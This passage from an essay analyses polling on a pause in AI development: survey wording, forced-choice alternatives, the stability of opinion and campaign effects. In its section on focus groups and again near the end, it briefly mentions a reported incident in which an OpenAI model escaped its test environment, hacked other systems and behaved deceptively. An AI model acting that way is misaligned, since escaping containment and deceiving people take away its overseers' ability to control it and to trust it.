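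Respondents' initial views may be more informative than how much those views changed. Before seeing any news, 24% of respondents in the Observatory's study said yes to a pause and 37% said "maybe". At about the same time, 57% supported a pause under YouGov's bare wording. The policies, samples and surrounding questions differed, so the "maybe" option can't explain the whole gap. Still, many people who would support a pause if asked to support or oppose it may hold that view loosely enough to choose "maybe" when they can. People in the middle should also be easier to persuade, so an argument may look more powerful when the survey offers a middle option.

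The Existential Risk Observatory accurately reported that majorities in all its surveys wanted a pause or would consider one, but those majorities include everyone who answered "maybe". Even after respondents read an article or watched a video about the danger, an average of only 39% gave a definite yes.

### Expert warnings and concrete incidents

YouGov's sentence presenting the supporters' case relied on the authority of the people who had signed the letter. Some evidence suggests that this is one of the weaker arguments. Of the eleven texts in AI Impacts' main poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of the risk of catastrophe, worse even than a placebo text about music. Arguments about familiar human failings getting out of control did best, ahead of those about hostile new agents.

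With so few people per argument, that ranking could be luck. A reader of the post also suggested that respondents may have moved towards a number they were shown, regardless of whether they trusted experts. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, and half of all respondents had started at 11% or higher.

Appeals to authority had a similar problem in focus groups in 2026. Engagious, a US research firm, tested scripts about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women, using dials that participants turned as they listened. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

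For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Participants also found the claim that AI is "dehumanizing" more convincing than the July script's claim that it makes people dumber, because users didn't think it was making *them* dumber.

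These were small, selected groups, and Engagious does not report how many people took part. The August participants were also different people, and they heard a script with several changes. The tests can help identify arguments to try in an experiment, but they can't measure how many points any argument moves support.

The same caution applies to the opposing script, which promised great advances in health, food production and the economy. Participants mostly didn't believe it. A campaign against a pause would probably write a more persuasive one, perhaps using a concern raised by some of the men in the conservative groups. They worried that nothing would make China hold back if the United States did, although most of them favoured a binding international agreement. On Chong and Druckman's account, leaving out a strong opposing argument, as YouGov and the Program for Public Consultation may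 have done with the one about China, could make support for a policy look more stable than it is.

The messenger's identity does not always matter. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly attributed the same claims to a scientist or a news outlet and found almost no difference in beliefs or policy views. But their texts were full of figures that readers could react to directly, whereas a sentence reporting only that important people are worried relies entirely on who those people are.

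### Changing beliefs about AI without changing policy views

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta measured both beliefs and support for policies, which makes their experiment especially useful. They assigned 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific to read a positive paragraph about AI and the environment, a negative one, or nothing. No group read both sides. The positive text said that AI, combined with efficiency policies and clean power, could cut carbon emissions from buildings by up to 90%. The negative text said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland.

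All the questions used scales from −100 to 100. The table shows the difference from the control group.

| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI heating and cooling systems | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Each text moved beliefs about five times as far as it moved support for regulation, and even the small effects on regulation are uncertain. The increase in support after the negative text meets the usual standard for significance only in a one-sided test, which assumes the direction of any effect in advance. The decrease after the positive text does not meet that standard even in a one-sided test, although the paper's abstract lists it as a finding.

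For subsidies, by contrast, the positive text raised support by three-quarters as much as it improved beliefs. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this was because the text was about saving energy in buildings, which is what the subsidies were for. The negative text was about AI in general and changed support much less. A text apparently has more effect on support for a policy when readers can see how the policy follows from it.

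People's views on regulation may also have been harder to shift. The control group averaged about 42 on the regulation question, well into the supportive half of the scale, but only 8.5 on the environmental one, close to neutral. Learning about Ireland's electricity use may make little difference to someone who already wants stricter rules for companies.

Battiston and colleagues found a similar gap between support for intervention in general and support for specific policies. Their pessimistic statement clearly raised the share of respondents who wanted politicians to intervene. But when respondents chose specific measures, all three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts, and some of those increases were barely distinguishable from chance. The optimistic and pessimistic statements did have different effects on support for taxing robots.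 A pause is also a specific measure, so an argument that persuades people that politicians should act on AI may add little to support for a pause.

Some people support strict measures on AI without accepting the argument that it could cause a catastrophe. Engagious's July participants favoured all six policies in the script, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Existential Risk Observatory's later update on its surveys, notes that even some respondents unaware of the extinction risk had supported a government-mandated pause. If people have several reasons to want limits on AI, strengthening or weakening one of them may not change their support much.

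The results from AI Impacts and the Harvard event are a poor guide to how support for a pause would change, because neither included a question about one. The closest item at Harvard was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement started at 93%, which left little room for an increase, and rose to 96%. A person can also agree with that statement and still oppose a halt to development.

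The Observatory's media study is still the main evidence that fuller arguments can substantially raise support for a pause itself. It also measured risk beliefs, and a companion post, *AI X-risk in the News*, covers those results. But the study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the 15-point rise in support came from the news items, or whether people changed their minds about the danger before they changed their minds about a pause.

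Outside surveys, high-profile warnings have had less visible effects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent statements about extinction, including the one whose wording Kestin and Soares borrowed, increased public interest in regulating AI, and argues that talking to the public directly about existential risk may not work. Interest is different from support, since a person can favour a pause without ever looking up AI regulation. But the finding fits one result of the experiments, that making people think about a danger doesn't automatically make them want a particular policy.

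## Whether the alternative on offer matters more than the arguments

Most of the experiments above changed what people read about AI and moved support for a policy by a few points. Changing the alternative to that policy may move support much more. In a June 2026 survey, likely voters preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safeguards to a nearly identical ban by 66% to 21%.

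### What people compare a pause with

A question that asks whether people support or oppose a pause names only one policy, so respondents decide for themselves what to compare it with. They might picture companies carrying on without any rules, or Congress passing a safety law. A forced choice, which makes respondents pick between two stated policies, removes that uncertainty.

Suppose she rates each policy from 0 to 10, and U is her rating. She prefers a pause if

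D = U(pause) − U(alternative)

is above zero. If she rates no regulation at 2, a pause at 5 and mandatory safeguards at 8, then D is +3 against no regulation and −3 against safeguards. She picks the pause in one question and rejects it in the other without having changed her mind about anything.

An argument, by contrast, changes the ratings themselves. If she reads that a pause would delay new medicines and lowers her rating of it from 5 to 3, she still prefers it to no regulation. Arguments change answers only among people for whom D was already close to zero. This is one reason an argument can change people's opinions but hardly affect poll results.

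Many polls on a pause leave the alternative unstated. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 US adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, while 16% opposed it. The pause would last "until stronger regulations are in place". Respondents who wanted the regulations without the pause could oppose it or say they were not sure, but they may well have supported it as the closest option.

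People can also support two policies that a forced-choice question would make them choose between. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. If the same people answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both policies. Supporting both can be consistent, since a government could impose a pause first and heavy regulation afterwards.

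### A ban that won and lost in the same survey

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. AIPI published the questions and results in *AI Toplines* (2026) and interpreted them in its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

Three of the questions compared three policies in pairs. With no regulation, the makers of AI models would face no new requirements, and users would be responsible for anything illegal. With safeguards, which the institute calls "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. The ban, which amounts to a pause of no fixed length, would make it "illegal for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe.

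| Choice | Preferred option | Other option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards or no regulation | Safeguards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 19% |
| Safeguards or ban | Safeguards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |

The share choosing the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was safeguards than when it was no regulation. It fell by 47 points among Democrats, 38 among Republicans and 41 among independents. The survey's margin of error is 4.2 points for the full sample. Even if only a third of the respondents had answered each question, the margin on the difference would be about 10 points, so chance can't explain the fall.

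All three results fit a public that ranks safeguards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Excluding respondents who were not sure, safeguards beat no regulation by 91% to 9%, the ban beat no regulation by 79% to 21%, and safeguards beat the ban by 76% to 24%. We can roughly estimate how many people hold each ranking if we assume that everyone has a fixed ranking and that nobody puts safeguards last, since they lie between the two extremes. In that case, 24% rank the ban first, 9% rank no regulation first, and 67% rank safeguards first. That 67% must include 55% who rank the ban second, to bring its total against no regulation to 79%, and 12% who rank it last.

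In this reconstruction, more than half the public chooses the ban in one question and rejects it in another while holding the same opinions. The calculation shows that a 42-point swing is no evidence that people's rankings change, though it doesn't prove that the rankings are fixed.

The AI Policy Institute concludes that the 63% looks more like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" than a demand for prohibition. That fairly describes people's first choice. But those who rank a ban second still prefer it to no regulation, and they might well support one if Congress passed no safeguards or if the safeguards didn't work. Whether 63% or 21% is the better guide to opinion depends on which alternative is realistic at the time.

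Elsewhere in the survey, a policy much like the ban won more support than the ban did in either pairing. When the institute asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. This statement had no rival policy beside it, did not use the word "ban", and covered a narrower set of systems. Its agree-disagree format also encourages people to agree whatever the content. The same survey could therefore be accurately quoted as showing 82%, 63% or 21% support for some kind of conditional halt.

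### The same test with local data centres

The institute repeated the exercise with a local ban on new data centres. Respondents chose between keeping them out of their community and allowing them, and the institute worded the ban identically in both questions.

When the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban, 21% chose to allow them and 22% were not sure. When the alternative was to allow them with safeguards on the AI systems, 38% chose the ban, 47% chose to allow them and 15% were not sure. Willingness to allow data centres therefore rose 26 points, while support for the ban fell 19 points and uncertainty fell 7. Some of the people who were unsure the first time probably disliked both options.

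The drop of 19 points is large, but safeguards led by only 9 points. That lead is only slightly larger than its margin of error, which is about 8 points if everyone answered the question. Democrats split 44% to 44%, while Republicans favoured regulated data centres by 54% to 29%.

The institute's report overstates how willing people are to have a data centre nearby. It says that majorities of both parties, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, accept a local data centre that comes with safeguards. Those figures are from a third question, which asked respondents to choose between data centres with and without safeguards and gave them no option to refuse both. When respondents could refuse, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans accepted a data centre.

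### Whether the options are evenly worded

A forced choice is fair only if the pollster describes the policies equally well. In AIPI's survey, the safeguards option sounds better than the alternatives. The pollster describes it as protection against extreme risks, including the use of AI to make bioweapons and AI "evading human control". A respondent could easily take this to mean the safeguards would work. The description mentions no drawbacks, such as expense for companies or slower progress.

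By contrast, the no-regulation option offers people nothing they might want. Respondents read only that there would be no requirements and that "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users". They did not read the benefits that supporters of light regulation would claim, such as cheaper products, faster medical research or a lead over China. Unsurprisingly, only 8% chose this option over a policy to stop bioweapons.

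The ban's wording could both raise and lower support. The condition about research makes the ban more attractive by giving a reason for it and implying that it will end. But "ban" and "illegal" are harsher than "pause", the 2023 open letter's word for the policy, and the earlier experiments with "forbid" and "allow" suggest that some people avoid the harsher verb whatever they think of the policy. The option also omits the likely drawbacks of a ban, including delayed benefits and the chance that other countries carry on.

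The uneven wording makes it harder to attribute the whole 42-point swing to the change of alternative. When safeguards replaced no regulation, respondents gained a new policy to choose, but they also read about bioweapons and loss of control, which the other pair of options did not mention. Those dangers are arguments for doing something about AI, and a ban would presumably address them too, but the text attaches them only to safeguards.

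The data centre options have a similar problem. The version with safeguards could include "job protections such as worker retraining", which would appeal to people with no interest in AI safety. But none of the listed safeguards covers noise, water or electricity bills, which neighbours may care about most, yet support for the ban still fell by 19 points.

The order of the questions could also matter. The toplines list the choice between safeguards and no regulation first among the three questions about a ban. If everyone answered in the listed order, respondents already knew about safeguards when they had to choose between a ban and no regulation. Some may have picked the ban because it was the only option left that included any rules. By the third question they had seen all three policies, and safeguards may have looked like a reasonable middle option.

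### The missing counterarguments

According to the institute's report, the survey's central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", and voters still chose mandatory standards. The report's description of the method says that most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. If so, the results would be relevant to whether support survives opposing arguments, as discussed in the previous sections.

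The published questionnaire does not support this. The three questions that compare the ban, safeguards and no regulation in pairs only describe the options, as do the three on data centres. The report's main chart shows six forced choices in which more respondents chose the option with safeguards. Respondents read arguments before only one of these, which asked whether companies or the government should lead on safety standards. They first read the claim that companies "understand the technology best", then the reply that the risks could affect the public and national security, and they chose the government by 62% to 24%.

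A respondent who chose safeguards over no regulation had not read that safeguards might slow innovation, so we can't tell from her answer whether her support would withstand that objection. The institute may have meant that the rival option is itself a counterargument, but offering someone a different policy doesn't tell her what is wrong with the first.

Other parts of the survey do include arguments. Two more forced choices begin with a case for each side, and in both, respondents favored oversight by close to 50 points. Eight support-or-oppose questions present what "supporters say" and how critics or opponents respond. One is about a bill that would require safety tests before companies release their most powerful systems. Respondents read supporters' claim that it would prevent large-scale harm and the opposing claim that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control.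 After reading both, 71% supported the bill and 13% opposed it.

Those eight questions have balanced wording and give some evidence that majorities can support oversight despite objections. But like the Program for Public Consultation's surveys, they had no comparison group that answered without reading the arguments, so they can't show what effect the arguments had.

The institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranges from 59% to 78% across eight "framings" and treats this as a test of wording. But the policies changed along with the words. The 59% is for letting government experts test models for national security risks under arrangements already made with companies, while the 78% is for mandatory standards when the alternative is no regulation. The report mentions split-sample experiments, another name for survey experiments. The toplines give the number of respondents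 for two questions that only some people answered, but not for any policy question, so readers can't tell which comparisons, if any, came from random assignment.

### Stricter rules or a lead over China

Of the eight questions that present arguments from supporters and critics, only one has critics mentioning China. In that question, on shared international safety standards, they warn that "adversaries like China" would continue developing AI without restrictions. That policy had the lowest support of the eight, at 55%, and the highest opposition, at 26%. International agreements might have been less popular anyway, but the result is a reason to look for polls that present this drawback to respondents directly.

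*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean ceding the country's lead to China. The polling firm had asked 2,299 registered voters a similar question in March 2025, when the stated downside was that American companies would become less competitive globally, and a majority also chose stricter rules.

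This is a harder test for regulation than AIPI's pairings because the winning option had a serious drawback, and one that voters cared about. In the 2025 survey, majorities wanted to maintain America's lead in AI and to slow China's development. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and an American lead, and put safety first when they have to choose. Republicans supported regulation less firmly. In 2025 a majority in every party favoured stricter rules, but for 2026 Swartz writes only that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it.

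*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" probably raised support for the first option, because few people would choose a careless one. The choice in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) was more balanced, because each option had a stated drawback. In that poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted them to move quickly, even if that led to mistakes.

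The size of these majorities may depend on how demanding the cautious option is. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated. Strict regulation is a more demanding option than carefulness, and a pause is more demanding still. A pause would also give foreign competitors a clearer chance to catch up than stricter rules would. Someone willing to risk losing ground to China for better rules might not take that risk for a pause, so we can't assume the Change Research majorities would also support one.

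### Slowing down without stopping

A preference for caution over speed also doesn't show whether people want to slow AI development or stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although they were also optimistic about scientific advances.

The AIPI results suggest how this could be consistent with the 67% support for a pause in Verasight's poll. Under the rough ranking above, a ban would beat no regulation by 79% to 21% among people with an opinion, but if all three policies were on offer, 67% would choose safeguards and 24% the ban. People who back a halt when the only alternative is to carry on as before may prefer a milder policy if it is offered.

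The words "slow" and "stop" are also hard to match to a pause. A six-month halt stops some work, but over a decade it is a modest slowdown. A person who told CBS News that she wanted AI slowed and not stopped could support the pause in the 2023 open letter because it would slow AI, or reject it because it would stop the largest projects for six months. The finding is better evidence against public support for a permanent end to AI development than against support for a temporary pause.

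Answers to questions about the pace of AI are even weaker evidence of which remedies people want. The finding in the title of *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) comes from an October release by the polling centre AP-NORC. Eight in ten adults also thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Someone with all of these opinions could want a pause, safety tests, retraining for workers or a combination of these.

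### A larger effect of a different kind

In YouGov's 2023 experiment, support for a pause differed by at most 4 points between wordings, while the shifts in AIPI's survey were 19 and 42 points. YouGov's respondents all judged the same pause, whereas AIPI's faced different choices. People can choose a policy over one alternative and reject it for another without changing their opinion of it, so AIPI's larger shifts do not show that opinion on AI is unstable or that YouGov missed a wording that would have changed responses more.

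A pollster could measure how much of the shift comes from the alternative and how much from its description by randomly varying the two separately. Every respondent would choose between a pause and one of two alternatives, either mandatory safeguards or no new rules. Within each pairing, a random half would also read one argument for a pause and one against. The descriptions of the options would be short and equally plain, and either both or neither would mention bioweapons.

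By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a fall in support from 57% to 38% when the alternative changes would take only about 105 people per group, compared with about 2,400 for a 4-point effect. The larger sample would also show whether arguments matter more when opinion is closely divided. Most people may favour a pause over no regulation so clearly that one more argument changes few answers. They might be easier to sway when the alternative is safeguards, and the small effects YouGov found might then be a poor guide to a debate in which both sides accept that some regulation is coming.

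## Whether stated support would survive a public campaign

Nearly all the AI experiments above measured what people thought minutes after reading an argument. A real campaign over an AI pause would last months, with paid advertising, constant news coverage and party leaders taking sides. Support that polls at 57% could collapse during such a campaign, because people who have barely thought about a pause have little reason to stick to their first answer. It could also harden if the campaign gave people who are vaguely uneasy about AI reasons for their unease.

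### Answers with no opinion behind them

The pessimistic case starts with political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which examined interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, more people should have switched over four years than over two, but on some questions hardly more did. Converse concluded that on the most extreme of these questions, about the role of government in housing and electric power, a minority held steady opinions and everyone else answered as if at random. Such seemingly random answers became known as non-attitudes.

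His model leads to a simple test. If a share s of people have fixed opinions and the rest answer at random each time, with the same overall spread of answers, the correlation between two rounds of interviews is

r = s

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same people in early 2026 and again that summer. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 for the impact they expected AI to have on the country and 0.55 for their views on new data centres nearby. Under Converse's model, about 64% of people would have firm opinions on the first question and about 55% on the second.

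Both estimates are rough. The 0.64 seems to leave out people who were unsure in either round, which makes opinion look firmer. The 0.55 is lower partly because some people changed their minds about data centres between rounds. Even people's reports of how often they themselves had used AI in the past month correlated at 0.66. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability Converse found, and that would apply here too. Opinions about AI therefore look much firmer than random answers, although a pause is a less familiar subject than a local data centre.

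Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* (2026) reports that when people were asked to choose between two statements about AI, the share who were unsure fell from roughly 16% in 2020 to about 9% in 2026. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, since people with no real opinion also pick an answer.

### Whatever comes to mind

John Zaller offered a different explanation for unstable answers in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He thought most people hold many considerations about an issue, some for a policy and some against, and answer a survey based on whichever ones come to mind at that moment.

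Suppose a respondent holds ten considerations about a pause, six in favour and four against. If she answers by recalling three at random and going with the majority, she will support a pause 67% of the time. If a campaign then adds four considerations against it, her chance of supporting a pause falls to 38%, even though she still believes everything she believed before. If supporters also add four of their own, her chance falls only to 59%.

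In this account, a sentence in a survey mostly changes which ideas come to mind first, while a long campaign changes the ideas people have to draw on. The small wording effects YouGov found in 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how much a campaign could change support, especially a one-sided campaign.

Zaller also explained who is likely to change. To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it, so her chance of changing is the product of two probabilities:

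P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept)

People who follow politics closely receive more messages but are better at rejecting those that conflict with their loyalties, so people who pay a middling amount of attention can be the most likely to change their minds. For example, if 20%, 60% and 90% of people with low, middling and high attention receive an unwelcome message, and 80%, 50% and 20% of those who receive it accept it, then 16%, 30% and 18% of the three groups change their minds.

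In this model, people use cues from political leaders to decide which messages to reject. Attentive people in both parties move towards a position when leaders of both parties support it, but attentive Democrats and Republicans move apart when their leaders disagree. A pause had no clear party label in April 2023, so YouGov's experiment couldn't show how people would respond if it gained one.

### Arguments people have already heard

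Pretreatment can also hide the effect of a campaign that has already begun. Druckman and Leeper (2012) examined pretreatment in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* through two studies, one that controlled what participants had seen beforehand and another on an issue already in the news. Earlier messages could leave people unmoved by the experiment's own message, particularly if they had formed strong attitudes.

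A simple case shows how much this could hide. Let e be the effect of an argument on someone who has never heard it, and p the share of respondents who have. If the earlier exposure moved people fully and lasted, and a second reading adds nothing, the experiment will find an effect of

(1 − p) × e

An argument that raises support by 10 points will appear to raise it by only 4 if 60% of respondents have already heard it. That would match the gap between YouGov's pro-only and bare arms. But it would also mean that the argument accounted for 6 of the 57 points in the bare arm, and that support among people who had not heard it was 51%. Nobody measured what share of people had already heard the argument in April 2023, so these numbers are only illustrative.

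### How fast persuasion fades

The effects of advertising often fade quickly. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues worked with an incumbent governor's campaign to randomize when and where about $2 million of television and radio advertising ran. They reported in *How Large and Long-Lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) that the television ads strongly affected voting preferences, but that these effects had mostly disappeared a week or so later.

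Longer arguments can have more lasting effects. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) gave people newspaper opinion pieces to read. Readers' views moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and a good part of that shift remained a month later.

A campaign can push opinion further if its effects fade slowly. Suppose a week of advertising against a pause lowers support by 4 points, and half of any effect disappears each week. Four weeks of advertising would lower support by 7.5 points, and the effect could never exceed 8 points however long the campaign ran. Three weeks after it stopped, only about 1 point would be left. If only a fifth of the effect disappeared each week, the limit would be 20 points. If effects fade quickly, opponents with money to advertise in the final weeks would have an advantage in a vote on a fixed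 date, but might do little to change what the public wants over several years.

The 2023 polls on an AI pause can't show how much of an argument's effect on support lasts, because YouGov and the Existential Risk Observatory didn't survey the same people again weeks after showing them an argument.

### How much people worry

People with a strong personal interest in an issue should be harder to persuade, and in 2023 few Americans had one in AI. From its April poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Its researchers warned that people may express concern when a pollster asks about AI but not think much about it otherwise, although they had no comparable figures for worry about other issues.

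Worry has grown since. Rethink Priorities repeated the question in Pulse, a large tracking survey, and by February to April 2025 the share worrying little or not at all had fallen to 56% of about 5,600 respondents (37% "only a little bit" and 19% not at all). A randomly chosen adult in 2025 had about a 59% chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, where 50% would mean no change. Compared with an adult from the summer of 2024, the chance was 51%, so most of the rise had happened by then. Rethink Priorities thought worry might be levelling off but could rise again after a major event involving AI.

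The 2026 figures come from different questions, so they can't directly extend that trend. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, well above the 37% of 2021 but the same as in 2023. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

People can expect AI to eliminate jobs without worrying about their own. Fox News found that 59% of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created and only 7% expected the reverse, yet 69% of employed voters were unconcerned about losing theirs. In the early 2026 round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 29% of adults, or about four in ten of those who were working, were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Many people therefore support limits on AI without feeling personally threatened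 by it, and they might be swayed by a campaign about what they would lose from a pause.

### Whether people can give reasons

Another check on non-attitudes is to ask people why they answered as they did. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with a statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed.

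| Reason for disagreeing | Share mentioning it |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |

Most of these people had evidently read the statement and were responding to its content rather than answering at random. Many objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war, and some of them still wanted AI monitored. But as the researchers acknowledge, people can invent a reason after choosing an answer, so a sensible explanation doesn't prove that they held the opinion before being asked.

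The evidence is thinner for supporters of a pause, who matter more for predicting future support. The researchers did not formally sort the supporters' comments, but noticed that many just repeated that AI was risky. Someone with only that general belief might have no reply to an opponent who said a pause would help China.

Events could also weaken some of the sceptics' reasons. More than a fifth said AI was not yet a threat, and one pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. Someone who held that view in 2023 might reconsider after using the systems of 2026 or reading about a system that escaped its test environment. A pause could therefore gain some supporters over time, even if advertising drove others away.

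### The slaughterhouse precedent

Polls on farming show how misleading a seemingly robust result can be. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, which later ran the AIMS survey on AI, found that 49% of US adults supported a ban on factory farming and 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses, though almost everyone in the country eats meat. Agricultural economists at Oklahoma State University repeated the slaughterhouse question in January 2018 and again got 47%. When asked, nearly three-quarters of those supporters said they had been aware that they would not be able to eat meat without slaughterhouses.

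Sceptical researchers had reproduced the original figure by repeating the survey exactly, but Rethink Priorities later found support close to 15% when it used fuller questions that made people consider the policy properly. Agreement among several polls that ask about a pause in similar words is therefore only weak evidence that they avoid the same problem.

There are two reasons to expect support to fall less for an AI pause than for a slaughterhouse ban. First, a slaughterhouse ban would take away something most respondents buy every week, so thinking it through would reveal a conflict with their own habits, while a pause on training more powerful systems would leave today's chatbots available. Second, people may feel that they ought to disapprove of factory farming and say so to look good, and there is less obvious pressure to favour a pause.

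In its 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities tested whether people were exaggerating their fears of AI to look responsible. It asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they believed it themselves. If people had been exaggerating, we would expect the share who said they believed it to be higher than the guesses. But the test was about extinction, and people may feel different pressures when asked about a pause.

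The argument from self-interest depends on what opponents say. They would try to show people what they stood to lose from a pause, and medicine looks like their best subject. Of 13 areas in the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys of 2026, medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to have a positive effect than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. If voters came to believe that a pause would delay a cancer drug, the pause would start to resemble the slaughterhouse ban. But the focus groups that heard promises of such medical advances in 2026 mostly didn't believe them.

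### When voters decide

In November 2024, about 36% of Denver voters supported a ban on slaughterhouses in the city, after a campaign in which opponents warned about lost jobs. Support was lower than in the 2017 poll, even though Denver is considerably more liberal than the country. Milder rules have won much more support from voters. In 2018, about 63% of California voters approved minimum space requirements for farm animals.

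Support for a contested ballot measure usually falls during the campaign. Bowler and Donovan, in *Demanding Choices* (1998), describe how voters who are unsure about a proposal tend to vote no. Opponents therefore only need to raise doubts, while supporters have to persuade people that the change is worth making.

California's Proposition 37 of 2012, which would have required labels on genetically modified food, is a useful comparison because it also concerned an unfamiliar technology that made people uneasy. In September, a University of Southern California and *Los Angeles Times* poll found 61% in favour and 25% against. Food and agricultural companies then outspent supporters by about five to one, with advertising that criticised the measure's cost and drafting. It lost with 48.6% of the vote. A similar fall of 12 points would reduce the support for a pause that YouGov found from 57% to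 45%.

By contrast, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the local ballot measures in November 2026. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

Residents in these votes were deciding about buildings near their homes, not about a pause, and opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. The measures also reached the ballot only where opposition was already strong, so the results overstate the support for restrictions in a typical town. But the votes do show that people will restrict part of the AI industry in real elections, where they have had time to hear the argument that the buildings bring jobs and tax revenue.

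Polls had shown that opposition growing stronger months earlier. Between the two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys of 2026, the share who *strongly* opposed new data centres in their area rose from 31% to 44%, which accounts for the whole increase in opposition. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Over the same months, people did not become more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. Public debate can evidently strengthen support for a restriction without changing how people feel about the technology, at least when the restriction concerns something visible and local.

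### The party cues of September 2026

Technology leaders signed the 2023 letter, and no president opposed it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, but two days later President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

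Trump's main argument against a slowdown was that China would gain an advantage. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders at Google also backed a coordinated slowdown, while Trump's allies dismissed the concerns behind it as overblown or self-serving. *AI's Brake War* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the Democrats Barack Obama and Kamala Harris called for public oversight.

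On Zaller's account, attentive Democrats and Republicans should start to diverge in their views in this situation. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss found no noticeable party difference on a pause. Surveys since then have found sizeable party gaps on several related questions.

| Survey | Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
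| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | Government has regulated AI too little | 77% | 53% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | Government has regulated AI too little | 80% | 58% |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September 2026 | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% |
| YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

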